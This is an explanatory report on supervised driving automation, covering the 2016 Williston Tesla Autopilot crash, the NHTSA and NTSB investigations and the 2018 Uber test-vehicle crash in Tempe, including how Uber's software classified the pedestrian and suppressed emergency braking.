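# Safety drivers and supervised driving automation: the 2018 Uber Tempe crash and the Autopilot investigations

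## What supervised driving automation asks of the human

Supervised driving automation steers, brakes and accelerates a road vehicle while a human watches the road and takes over when the system fails. Carmakers sell it to the public. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, follows the traffic ahead and keeps the car centered in its lane, and the company's more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets and turns. Developers of driverless cars also use supervised automation in road tests, with a paid employee in the driver's seat. In both cases the human is the last safeguard and may have only a few seconds to respond when the system does not react to a truck or a pedestrian.

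Investigators in the United States have studied failures of that safeguard since May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove beneath a tractor-trailer in Williston, Florida, killing its driver. On March 18, 2018, a test vehicle controlled by Uber's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat. The fullest account of that crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

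### Car owners and safety drivers

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is the relevant one for these cases. A Level 2 system continuously controls both speed and steering at the same time, but only in some conditions, typically free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather, according to the society's magazine, SAE Update (2022). The driver monitors the system and handles everything else. A system at Level 3 or above is an automated driving system (ADS), which SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines as one that performs the complete driving task. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and conditions for which it is designed.

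According to SAE's chart for the general public, reproduced in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a person using a Level 2 feature is driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", while a person in the driver's seat with a Level 3, 4 or 5 feature switched on is not. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted, is a separate safety function that a vehicle at any level may have.

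The Uber vehicle is hard to place on this scale. Uber designed its software to do all the driving on routes it had mapped beforehand, including lane changes, turns, overtaking and stops at traffic lights, so by design it was an ADS. But it was still under development and its makers had to expect errors, so the person at the wheel had duties much like those of a Level 2 driver. NTSB lists these as watching the road and the system, keeping hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, recording unusual events on a tablet computer, and taking control in an emergency. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* calls the person who does this job a safety driver. Uber's term was "vehicle operator".

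A Tesla owner buys Autopilot as a convenience and chooses when to use it. The only check on the owner is whatever driver monitoring the car has, such as a sensor that detects force on the steering wheel or a camera aimed at the face. A safety driver has training, company rules and an employer who can review video of the shift. These should make the safety driver more dependable, but the job is to watch unfinished software for hours. In Tempe, the vehicle was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop that evening when it hit Herzberg.

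The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) holds in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) that a Level 2 system should help the driver monitor it, with attention checks and limits on use that suit the system's capabilities. On that view, the manufacturer has a duty to help the driver keep watching, even though watching is the driver's duty.

### The steps of a takeover

A rescue by the human supervisor requires five things to go right, in this order:

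1. Look. The supervisor's eyes have to be on the road. Hands on the wheel do not guarantee it.
2. Notice the hazard. Someone can face forward and still miss a dark shape at the edge of the scene, or have no reason to scan that part of it yet.
3. Judge that the system will not handle it.
4. Decide what to do: brake, steer, or both.
5. Act, while there is still enough road left for the action to help.

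Ordinary drivers go through most of these steps too, but the third is peculiar to supervision. A driver who sees a stopped truck ahead brakes, whereas a supervisor has usually watched the car slow down for such things many times and has to work out whether it is about to do so again. Intervening at every doubtful moment would make the automation pointless and, in a test vehicle, spoil the test, so supervisors are tempted to wait for a sign that something is wrong. That sign may be only that the car hasn't braked, which takes time to recognize.

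Drivers cannot rely on the automation to hand back control in time for them to prevent a crash. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined sixteen crashes of Teslas into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles and found that Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than one second before the first impact. By then, a driver who had not already begun to respond could do little.

All five steps have to fit between the moment the hazard comes into view and the last moment when braking or steering would still make a difference. In Tempe, NTSB estimated, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start to respond. The vehicle approached at 45 mph, or 66 feet per second, so it would have covered between 130 and 260 feet in that time. A glance at a phone or tablet can use up most of that time.

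### Automation complacency

People who supervise machines tend to watch them less closely than they should, which researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB defines it as a drop in performance that results from an operator's inadequate monitoring of an automated system. This definition applies whatever the reason for the poor monitoring, even though "complacency" sounds like a reproach. An older NASA definition that the board also cites does include a state of mind, described as "self-satisfaction" and an unjustified assumption that all is well.

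Complacency depends partly on the task and is lower when the task is simple. It also depends on how often the automation fails, and people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The board draws on research in industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation for this.

Someone supervising a car that makes a serious mistake every five miles gets constant practice at catching mistakes, and will soon have a fright if they look away for long. If the car makes such a mistake only every 5,000 miles, the supervisor may go months without having to intervene. Looking away has no consequences on almost every trip, so the supervisor comes to believe it is safe, and is both out of practice and not expecting the mistake when it does come.

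A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. The rate of unrescued failures is the rate at which the system fails multiplied by the share of failures that the human misses:

unrescued failures per mile = failures per mile × share missed

Suppose, for illustration, that the supervisor of the clumsy car misses one mistake in 10,000, so that the car has one unrescued failure every 50,000 miles. If the supervisor of the smoother car misses one mistake in ten, that car has unrescued failures at the same rate, and the human's inattention has cancelled a thousandfold improvement in the software. If that supervisor missed only one mistake in 100, the smoother car would be ten times safer than the clumsy one.

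Complacency could make roads more dangerous as automation improves, but whether it does depends on how quickly attention declines as failures become rarer, which has to be measured. Developers cannot safely assume that a person who reliably caught an early version's mistakes will catch those of a later, better version. NTSB has found complacency among people supervising systems on both sides of the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. Its probable causes for the Williston crash and for a January 2018 Autopilot crash in Culver City, California, both included driver inattention and overreliance on the automation, and it described the Uber operator's long visual distraction as a typical effect of complacency.

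### The two federal bodies

NTSB and NHTSA both investigate these crashes, but with different powers and purposes. Congress gave NTSB, an independent agency, the job of finding the probable causes of transportation accidents. It publishes those causes with safety recommendations, which it cannot enforce. It does not assign fault or blame, so a finding of probable cause may describe what a driver did wrong without deciding whether the driver or the company behind the vehicle is legally liable. Federal law also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the matters it covers, so a family that sues a carmaker has to prove its case with other evidence.

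NHTSA sets minimum safety standards for new vehicles and acts against defects, while the states regulate how people operate vehicles on public roads. When NTSB finished its Tempe report in late 2019, NHTSA had no required standards for automated driving systems, or even for automatic emergency braking. A defect case, however, does not depend on such a standard. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) explains that the legal test is whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury if a crash occurs.

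NHTSA reasoned in 2022 that a system may be defective even when people misuse it, particularly if its design or operation makes the misuse foreseeable. This principle of foreseeable misuse is important for supervised automation because a manufacturer can respond to almost any crash by saying that the driver should have been watching. The regulator can then ask whether the manufacturer should have expected the driver's inattention.

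A defect inquiry normally begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA asks the manufacturer for technical data and records of complaints and crashes, then considers whether they point to an unreasonable risk. If it needs more information, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, where it may run its own tests, inspect crashed vehicles and request comparable data from other manufacturers. Members of the public can also prompt an inquiry by filing a defect petition, which the agency grants or denies before opening any formal investigation. Case numbers include the stage and year, so PE21-020 was a preliminary evaluation from 2021 and EA22-002 was an engineering analysis from 2022.

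Most recalls happen without an order from NHTSA. A manufacturer must file a defect report within five working days after it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect, and must offer owners a free remedy. During an inquiry, NHTSA discusses its findings with the company, which ordinarily files the report before the agency reaches a formal decision. If the company refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, and the Department of Justice can go to court to compel one. Some remedies don't require a workshop visit. According to Popular Science's *Tesla’s latest Autopilot recall update affects nearly every vehicle in the US*, Tesla was to carry out the December 2023 recall of about two million cars through an over-the-air software update.

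If NHTSA doubts that a remedy works, it can open a recall query to check whether the manufacturer has fixed the problem it admitted. It opened one on that Autopilot recall (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). An inquiry that ends without a recall also doesn't formally settle whether a defect exists. When NHTSA closed a preliminary evaluation of Teslas that slowed suddenly for no visible reason, it said that the closing was not a finding that no defect exists.

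These inquiries are slow. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for a preliminary evaluation or a recall query and 18 months for an engineering analysis. In the Autopilot case, the preliminary evaluation took almost ten months and the engineering analysis more than 22. Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA On Failure To Meet Deadlines For Safety Investigations* reported that government auditors sampled 35 investigations from 2018 to 2021, when the targets were shorter, and found that 33 had missed them. Meanwhile the cars stay on the road, and the manufacturer may change their software several times before the agency finishes examining the version it started with.

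### Main events

- May 2016: A Tesla on Autopilot drives beneath a tractor-trailer in Williston, Florida; its driver dies.
- About October 2017: Uber begins testing with one operator in each vehicle instead of two.
- January 2018: A Tesla on Autopilot hits a vehicle stopped at an emergency scene in Culver City, California.
- March 18, 2018: An Uber test vehicle kills Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona.
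- November 19, 2019: NTSB adopts its report on the Tempe crash.
- June 29, 2021: NHTSA orders companies to report crashes that involve Level 2 systems or an ADS.
- August 13, 2021: NHTSA opens its preliminary evaluation of Autopilot.
- June 8, 2022: NHTSA upgrades the Autopilot case to an engineering analysis.
- December 12, 2023: Tesla files a recall that covers every model equipped with Autopilot.
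- April 25, 2024: NHTSA closes the engineering analysis and opens a recall query on the remedy.
- October 17, 2024: NHTSA opens an inquiry into FSD crashes in poor visibility.
- June 2025: Tesla launches a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, as UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* notes.
- October 2025: NHTSA opens another FSD inquiry, into possible traffic violations such as running red lights.
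- March 18, 2026: The visibility inquiry becomes an engineering analysis, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).
- October 9, 2026: With NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency takes up a petition about Tesla robotaxis.
- November 18, 2026: Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe federal filings that list one of the two systems as engaged in each crash.

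## The 2016 Williston crash and the first two federal conclusions

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown, 40, was driving east in his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He was on US-27A, a four-lane divided highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across his lanes toward a side road. The car hit the right side of the semitrailer and passed underneath it, and the impact sheared off the roof. The car continued for about 910 feet, through two wire fences and into a utility pole. Brown died and the truck driver was unhurt.

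NHTSA closed its defect investigation in January 2017 without seeking a recall. Nearly eight months later, NTSB named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor in the crash.

### The last 41 minutes

The Tesla had no standard event data recorder, so the board depended on Tesla and its proprietary software to retrieve and interpret the car's data. The trip began in Cedar Key, where Brown had just finished a job, and lasted 41 minutes. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was active for 37 of those minutes. In that time the car detected his hands on the steering wheel seven times, for 25 seconds in total, about 1 percent of the time. The longest period between alerts with no hands detected was nearly six minutes.

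The message "Hold Steering Wheel" appeared on the instrument panel seven times, and six times a chime followed. The warnings never reached the next stage, a louder chime. Brown touched the wheel seven times, which suggests that he mostly took hold of it when the car prompted him.

The data give this sequence for the end of the trip:

- 6.4 minutes before impact: The car slows almost to a stop and Brown takes manual control.
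- 6.2 minutes: He switches Autosteer on again.
- 1 minute 51 seconds: He raises the set speed to 74 mph, on a road with a 65 mph limit. This is his last recorded input.
- 1 minute 35 seconds: From here on, the car detects no vehicle ahead of it.
- About 10.4 seconds: The car reaches a crest 1,132 feet from the intersection, and the two drivers can see each other.
- Impact: The car hits the trailer at 74 mph. Neither Brown nor the car has braked or steered away.

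The 10.4 seconds is an upper limit on Brown's time to respond, because a witness said the Tesla came over the crest before the truck began its turn. NHTSA's reconstruction found that the truck was in his view for at least seven seconds. Both figures are well above the 2 to 4 seconds that NTSB later estimated for the operator in Tempe. NTSB concluded that either driver at Williston had time to prevent the crash.

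NTSB inferred that Brown was inattentive in those seconds from his lack of any response and the long periods with his hands off the wheel, but it could not determine why. It found no evidence of fatigue, alcohol or drugs, and no sign that he was using his phone or a laptop, although damage to the phone and one laptop left the examination inconclusive. The Florida Highway Patrol cited the truck driver for failing to yield. The truck driver had used marijuana at some point before the crash, but NTSB could not establish whether it had impaired him.

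The car did not respond because Tesla had not designed it to respond to crossing traffic. Its automatic emergency braking required both the camera and the radar to detect the same target. The camera's software recognized vehicles from a large set of images of their rear ends, and the radar was set to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. The side of a crossing trailer met neither condition. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of its investigation, describes this limitation as normal for the time. The agency surveyed a dozen carmakers and found none whose braking system was designed for crossing traffic through the 2016 model year. In its track tests, neither a Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a target crossing its path. If the truck driver failed to yield, avoiding a collision therefore depended on Brown.

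### How the car checked for hands on the wheel

Autopilot judged the driver's engagement mainly by torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. The weight of a driver's hands was enough to register. According to NHTSA, the system also counted use of the turn signal and of the stalk that sets the cruising speed. When it detected none of these for long enough, the software in Brown's car, version 7.1, went through the following steps:

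1. "Hold Steering Wheel" appeared on the instrument panel. Above 45 mph this took between one and five minutes, and came sooner if there was no vehicle ahead. At 45 mph or less it did not appear at all, except on sufficiently sharp curves.
2. After another 15 seconds, a chime sounded.
3. After another 10 seconds, a louder chime sounded, followed by a final message telling the driver to put hands on the wheel.
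4. If the driver still did nothing for five seconds, the car slowed down in its lane. It would eventually stop there with its hazard lights flashing.

Touching the wheel canceled the warnings and restarted the timer. In version 7.1, a driver could repeat this for the whole trip, as Brown did.

Tesla changed the rules in September 2016 with software version 8. On a divided highway at more than 45 mph, the first message now appeared after three minutes behind another vehicle or two minutes on an open road. The update also added a lockout, or "strikeout", which official sources describe differently. In the body of its report, NTSB wrote that three separate warnings would make Autosteer unavailable for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. In an appendix, it wrote that any three warnings would disable Autopilot for the rest of the trip, and that ignoring one full sequence of warnings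 would disable it until the next restart. NHTSA described the lockout as a penalty for failing to respond adequately to the alerts. Taken literally, both of NTSB's three-warning versions would have shut Autosteer off partway through Brown's trip, which had seven warnings. Under NHTSA's description, he might have kept it, since he always responded before the second chime.

Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention because driving depends on sight. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, or watch the road closely without touching the wheel. Version 7.1 could also allow five minutes to pass before its first message, and a car at 74 mph travels more than six miles in that time.

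Version 8 shortened that interval, but perhaps not enough to have helped Brown. He changed the set speed 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. If that counted as engagement, as NHTSA's description implies, the new two-minute limit would not have expired before he reached the truck. A European regulation that NTSB cited, then due to take effect in early 2018, required lane-keeping systems to warn the driver after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and to switch off in a controlled manner after one minute. Cadillac's 2018 CT6 instead used an infrared camera on the steering column to track the driver's head position.

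### NHTSA finds no defect trend

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE16-007 on June 28, 2016, to examine automatic emergency braking and Autopilot in 43,781 Tesla Model S and Model X cars. It closed the case on January 19, 2017, reporting no defect in the design or performance of either system and no incident in which either had failed to work as designed. It reasoned that Autopilot required the driver's "continual and full attention" and that such systems could not brake for crossing traffic.

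Besides telling drivers to pay attention, NHTSA reviewed other crashes in which airbags had deployed while Autopilot was on or within 15 seconds of its turning off. Many seemed to involve driver behavior, such as distraction, driving too fast for the conditions, or confusion about whether Autosteer was on. Most had developed in less than three or four seconds. NHTSA put the distraction at Williston at seven seconds or more, a length it called "uncommon, but foreseeable".

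Whether a manufacturer could foresee misuse mattered legally. In a footnote, the agency cited a 1975 appeals court decision in a case against General Motors as authority for the principle of foreseeable misuse. In another, it acknowledged that drivers do not always read the manual and that manufacturers must therefore "design with the inattentive driver in mind". The agency ordered Tesla to describe the kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered during development that a driver might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated.

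NHTSA counted Tesla's attention to misuse in the company's favor, though it could have counted against Tesla, which had foreseen what seems to have happened at Williston. Before the wide release of Autopilot, Tesla had evaluated the potential for misuse, then tested and validated safeguards, and NHTSA concluded that these steps appeared to have dealt with any unreasonable risk. The agency's report contains no measurements of how well the steering-wheel checks kept drivers watching the road. It also credits Tesla for the strikeout rule, which the company introduced more than four months after Brown's death.

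The agency said that it had identified no safety-related defect trend "at this time" and that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

### NTSB faults the design

The board adopted its report on September 12, 2017. It found that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's operational design contributed to the crash because it let Brown disengage from driving for a long time and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance and warnings.

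The second part of that criticism is about where he used Autopilot. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads with an attentive driver, but let drivers switch it on wherever the car could detect lane markings.

The software capped speed lower on some roads than on others, but it did not block its own use on any type of road. US-27A has intersections and driveways, so it is not a limited-access road, yet the software classed it as "preferred" and would have let Brown set a speed of up to 90 mph.

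Brown may have been within Autopilot's operational design domain when he crashed, although the board's wording implies otherwise. Tesla told NHTSA that Autosteer was for highways with a center divider and clear lane markings, and US-27A had a wide median. Board member Christopher Hart agreed with the report but, in a separate statement, called the manual's warning ambiguous because US-27A is arguably a highway. The board had a stronger example in State Road 24, which Brown had taken earlier in the trip, because Autopilot also worked there even though the road had no center divider.

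Two of the resulting recommendations went to Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo, the manufacturers that NTSB listed as having Level 2 systems:

- H-17-41 asked them to build in safeguards that limit the use of automated control systems to the conditions for which they designed them.
- H-17-42 asked them to develop better ways of sensing the driver's level of engagement, and of alerting the driver when it is lacking.

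Under the first recommendation, drivers would no longer choose which roads to use the system on. The second did not require a camera or any other particular technology. In a companion recommendation, H-17-38, the board asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had carried out the first. The board discussed the manufacturers' responses in its reports on later Autopilot crashes.

Hart, joined by the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead ordinary drivers to believe they need not pay attention, a question NHTSA had placed outside its investigation. He objected to the last step of the warning sequence, in which the car stops in its travel lane, because this may cause a serious collision on a fast road.

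### Where the agencies disagreed

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two agencies were answering different questions. NHTSA was deciding whether the cars as a group had a defect that called for a recall. NTSB was explaining a single crash, and could recommend improvements to a product even if it broke no rule and had no legal defect. Both agreed that the emergency braking had worked as designed, but a system can work as designed and still have a design that contributes to a crash.

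NHTSA and NTSB did disagree about driver monitoring. NHTSA accepted Tesla's safeguards as an adequate answer to foreseeable inattention, while NTSB found that the steering-wheel checks were "not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement". The law did not require NHTSA to accept the safeguards, given the court decision it had cited. NTSB had no broad measurement of how Tesla owners behaved, and relied on Brown's trip and on earlier research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. But the trip was strong evidence that the checks did not ensure engagement, because Brown had met the system's requirements for 37 minutes with 25 seconds of contact with the wheel. NHTSA's second Autopilot investigation, which it opened in 2021, ended after a recall, unlike the first.

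### The 40 percent claim

In its closing report, NHTSA also used mileage and airbag data from Tesla to calculate that the cars' crash rate had fallen by almost 40 percent after Autosteer was installed. Tesla cited the figure in its defense after another fatal Autopilot crash in March 2018.

NHTSA's data file, which the government later released, shows 86 airbag deployments in about 64.8 million miles before Autosteer installation and 192 in about 235.9 million miles afterward. The rate fell 39 percent, from 1.33 deployments per million miles to 0.81. According to a footnote, the second figure covered all driving after installation, whether or not the driver had Autopilot on, so even a correct figure would not have shown how safe the cars were under Autopilot. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that in May 2018 NHTSA called the analysis a "cursory comparison" and said that it had not assessed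 Autosteer's effectiveness.

Quality Control Systems, a statistics firm in Maryland, had asked for the data in February 2017 and sued for it that June. The government released it in November 2018. The firm's analysis, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), traced the fall to missing mileage. For many cars, Tesla had supplied odometer readings from some time before and some time after the installation, or only the later reading. NHTSA counted the miles between the two readings, or all the miles before the later one, as zero.

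This inflated the "before" rate more than the "after" rate. The agency counted 18 airbag deployments before Autosteer in a group of cars for which it counted no miles before Autosteer. Removing those 18 lowers the "before" rate to 1.05 and reduces the drop to about 22 percent. Another 8,881 cars had gaps between their two mileage readings, totaling about 59 million miles. If half of those miles were driven before the installation and half after, both rates would be about 0.72 and there would be no improvement. Nobody knows the true split, so this only illustrates how much the result depended on the missing data.

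Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete mileage records from before and after Autosteer was installed. Among those cars, the rate of airbag deployments rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Tesla objected that the firm had dismissed all the other cars, according to Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*. Randy Whitfield, the firm's president, denied that the firm had dismissed anything, according to Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*.

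The 59 percent rise is weak evidence that Autosteer caused crashes. Quality Control Systems Corp. said it could not vouch for Tesla's data, and in its statistical model, cars driven farther were, oddly, less likely to have had an airbag deployment. Tesla had also introduced other safety features during the period, including automatic emergency braking, and NHTSA had not requested data on similar Teslas without Autopilot for comparison. The firm cited an insurance study that found 13 percent fewer collision claims among cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in injury or property damage claims. But the criticism did establish that NHTSA's figure could not support the claim that Autosteer had made the cars safer.

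A sound comparison would need the number of miles people drive with each system switched on. In its Williston report, the board had recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report those miles, along with crashes (H-17-40). In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal were still asking the agency for such a rule, in a letter about Tesla's safety claims for FSD (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

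## Tempe, 2018: how the software left the emergency to the operator

Tesla had not designed the car in the Williston crash to respond to crossing traffic. In Tempe, by contrast, the radar on Uber's test vehicle detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her from then on. But the software did not predict that she would be in the vehicle's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then the situation counted as an emergency, and Uber had designed the software to leave emergencies largely to the operator.

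Herzberg, 49, was walking east across the northbound side of N. Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m., pushing a bicycle at her left side. She had set out from the median, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Signs on the median told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, although a brick pattern there looked like a footpath. The Uber vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, was in the right-hand through lane, and to reach that lane she had to cross the beginning of two left-turn lanes and then the left through lane. Streetlights lit the road. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that the NTSB considered a strong sign of impairment, and the board counted her crossing there as a contributing factor.

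### From detection to impact

The Volvo had radars and cameras on all sides and a lidar unit, which measures distance with laser light, on the roof. The software combined their data to detect objects, label each one and predict where it would go. Its four labels were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", for anything it could not identify. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

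Uber gave investigators the recorded data and a playback of what the sensors had detected, from which they built a timeline. The main entries are these:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
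| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left through lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, fully in its path |
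| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, fully in its path |

The operator looked back up at the road about a second before the impact and took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it, which switched the automation off. The Volvo hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Herzberg died at the scene.

The Volvo slowed from about 45 to 39 mph because its route included a right turn at the next intersection, not because the software was braking for her. The software had planned this slowdown 3.6 seconds before the impact.

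The NTSB's preliminary report, published in May 2018, gave slightly different figures. According to Urbanism Next's summary, *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, the sensors first registered Herzberg about six seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 43 mph, and the software determined that emergency braking was necessary 1.3 seconds before impact. The table follows the final report.

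### How each new label discarded her movement

The software used an object's goal and tracking history to predict its path. The goal depended on the object's label and location. For example, an object labeled "vehicle" in a travel lane would normally have the goal of driving along that lane. The tracking history consisted of the positions where the software had already detected the object.

Each time the software changed Herzberg's label, it stopped using her earlier tracking history. The label "other" also came with no goal. The software treated objects with that label as stationary and did not count them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the Volvo's path.

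This explains the odd sequence in the table. At 4.2 seconds the label changed from "other" to "vehicle", the history disappeared, and the software predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds the software had a little history under the new label. It combined this with the goal for a vehicle and predicted that she would travel up the left through lane, alongside the Volvo. The label then changed several more times in about a second, with the same effect each time. When it became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, the software again predicted first that she would stay still, then that she would follow the lane.

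Herzberg was walking across the lanes. A record of her positions since the first detection would have shown this, but the software never had one. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, its lidar history under the current label covered only 0.3 and 0.1 seconds, respectively. The NTSB does not explain how the software weighed history against goals, so it is unclear how long a label would have had to last before her sideways movement outweighed the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane.

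At 1.5 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was partly in the Volvo's lane, the software again classified her as "other." It planned to steer around her on the right, which would have made sense for a stationary object, but she was walking toward that side. Three tenths of a second later, the software determined that it could no longer steer around her.

Briefly labeling Herzberg a pedestrian would not have been enough for the software to predict that she would cross the road. Uber had not programmed it to assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's observed speed and direction, but only if it kept detecting that person and labeling them as a pedestrian.

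The NTSB's explanation of why the software never classified her as a pedestrian is less clear. In describing the data, the board attributes the failure to the lack of a crosswalk and to a design that did not account for jaywalking. In its analysis, however, it writes that the software could identify pedestrians and treats the missing goal as a separate limitation, adding that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. The missing goal clearly made her path harder to predict, but it does not obviously explain why the software classified a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle.

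Uber had good reason to expect people to cross the road there or on a similar road. Its test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company trained operators for such encounters on a closed course, using motorized dummies. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. The board accepted that unfinished software could make recognition errors, but it expected Uber to have other safeguards for when that happened.

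### A second without braking

In ordinary driving, the software avoided objects by slowing the car or steering gently. Its separate emergency procedure limited deceleration to 7 meters per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 g, and limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 meters per second cubed (m/s³). A low jerk limit makes braking smoother but delays its full force.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the investigation, and the final report describe the procedure, which amounts to this:

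1. Work out what it would take to avoid the collision. If the answer is deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³, the situation is an emergency.
2. Withhold braking for one second and give no alert. This is action suppression. Meanwhile, check whether the hazard is real and look for another path. The operator can take over at any time.
3. If the hazard is still there after one second, work out whether braking within the two limits would avoid the collision.
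4. If it would, brake as hard as the limits allow.
5. If it would not, sound an alert and begin to slow down gradually. Do not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

In Tempe, action suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact. When it ended, braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, so the software followed step 5. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the Volvo was about 12 feet from Herzberg. Because of a communication delay, the data do not show whether the gradual slowing began before the operator took the wheel.

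The procedure left little chance of automatic braking in a real emergency. A situation counted as an emergency only if braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, and after another second of driving toward the same obstacle, such braking would be even less likely to work. The software could reach step 4 only if something had changed during that second, such as the person moving on, or if the first estimate had been wrong. If the hazard was real and stayed in the vehicle's path, the software alerted the operator at least a second late.

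Under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, deceleration would take 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s². Only 1.2 seconds remained when the software recognized the emergency. The Volvo was already slowing slightly for the turn, which would have shortened the build-up a little, but it would still have taken nearly all the time left. Even if the software had started braking immediately, the car would have hit Herzberg at between 32 and 35 mph instead of 39.

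The same limits would have been adequate if the software had predicted her path earlier. They allow the vehicle to stop from 44 mph in about 135 feet, a distance it covers at that speed in a little over two seconds. The radar detected her at 350 feet, so the software had more than three seconds in which a correct prediction would have let the vehicle stop without any emergency procedure.

Uber said it had introduced action suppression because software still under development could detect a hazard where none existed and make the vehicle brake or swerve violently. The worry was reasonable, since a vehicle that brakes hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its test vehicles in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. NTSB does not say whether sudden braking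 led to any of these.

The NTSB accepted part of Uber's argument, writing that a momentary pause "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system that is bound to make errors. It objected to combining the pause with a rule against braking hard when a collision had become unavoidable. False alarms are a reason to check a hazard before braking, but a much weaker reason not to brake if the hazard is still there after a second of checking. The NTSB concluded that the ban on braking merely to reduce an impact had made testing on public roads more dangerous.

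According to Urbanism Next's summary, Uber said in 2018 that it did not enable emergency braking under computer control, to reduce the potential for "erratic vehicle behavior". The final report shows that the software could in fact brake fairly hard, but only within its limits and only if this would prevent the collision. Under either description, the software left the emergency in Tempe to the operator.

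The operator was thus the main protection in an emergency, and by then Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. Uber expected the operator to intervene if a collision was truly imminent, but not if the software had merely made an error. The software had to determine the same thing, but it did not alert the operator while it was doing so. An alert at the start of action suppression would have come one second earlier. That may not have been enough time for a distracted operator to stop the vehicle, but the alert would have added little risk, because a false alert does not cause a violent maneuver. Too many false alerts could have taught operators to ignore them, though.

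### Why Volvo's own systems were off

The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, which combined collision warning with automatic emergency braking. It could detect pedestrians, bicyclists and large animals as well as vehicles. City Safety worked normally in manual driving but switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Volvo had given Uber the access needed to disable it.

The two companies gave investigators the same explanation. Uber's radars operated on the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if it received braking commands from both systems.

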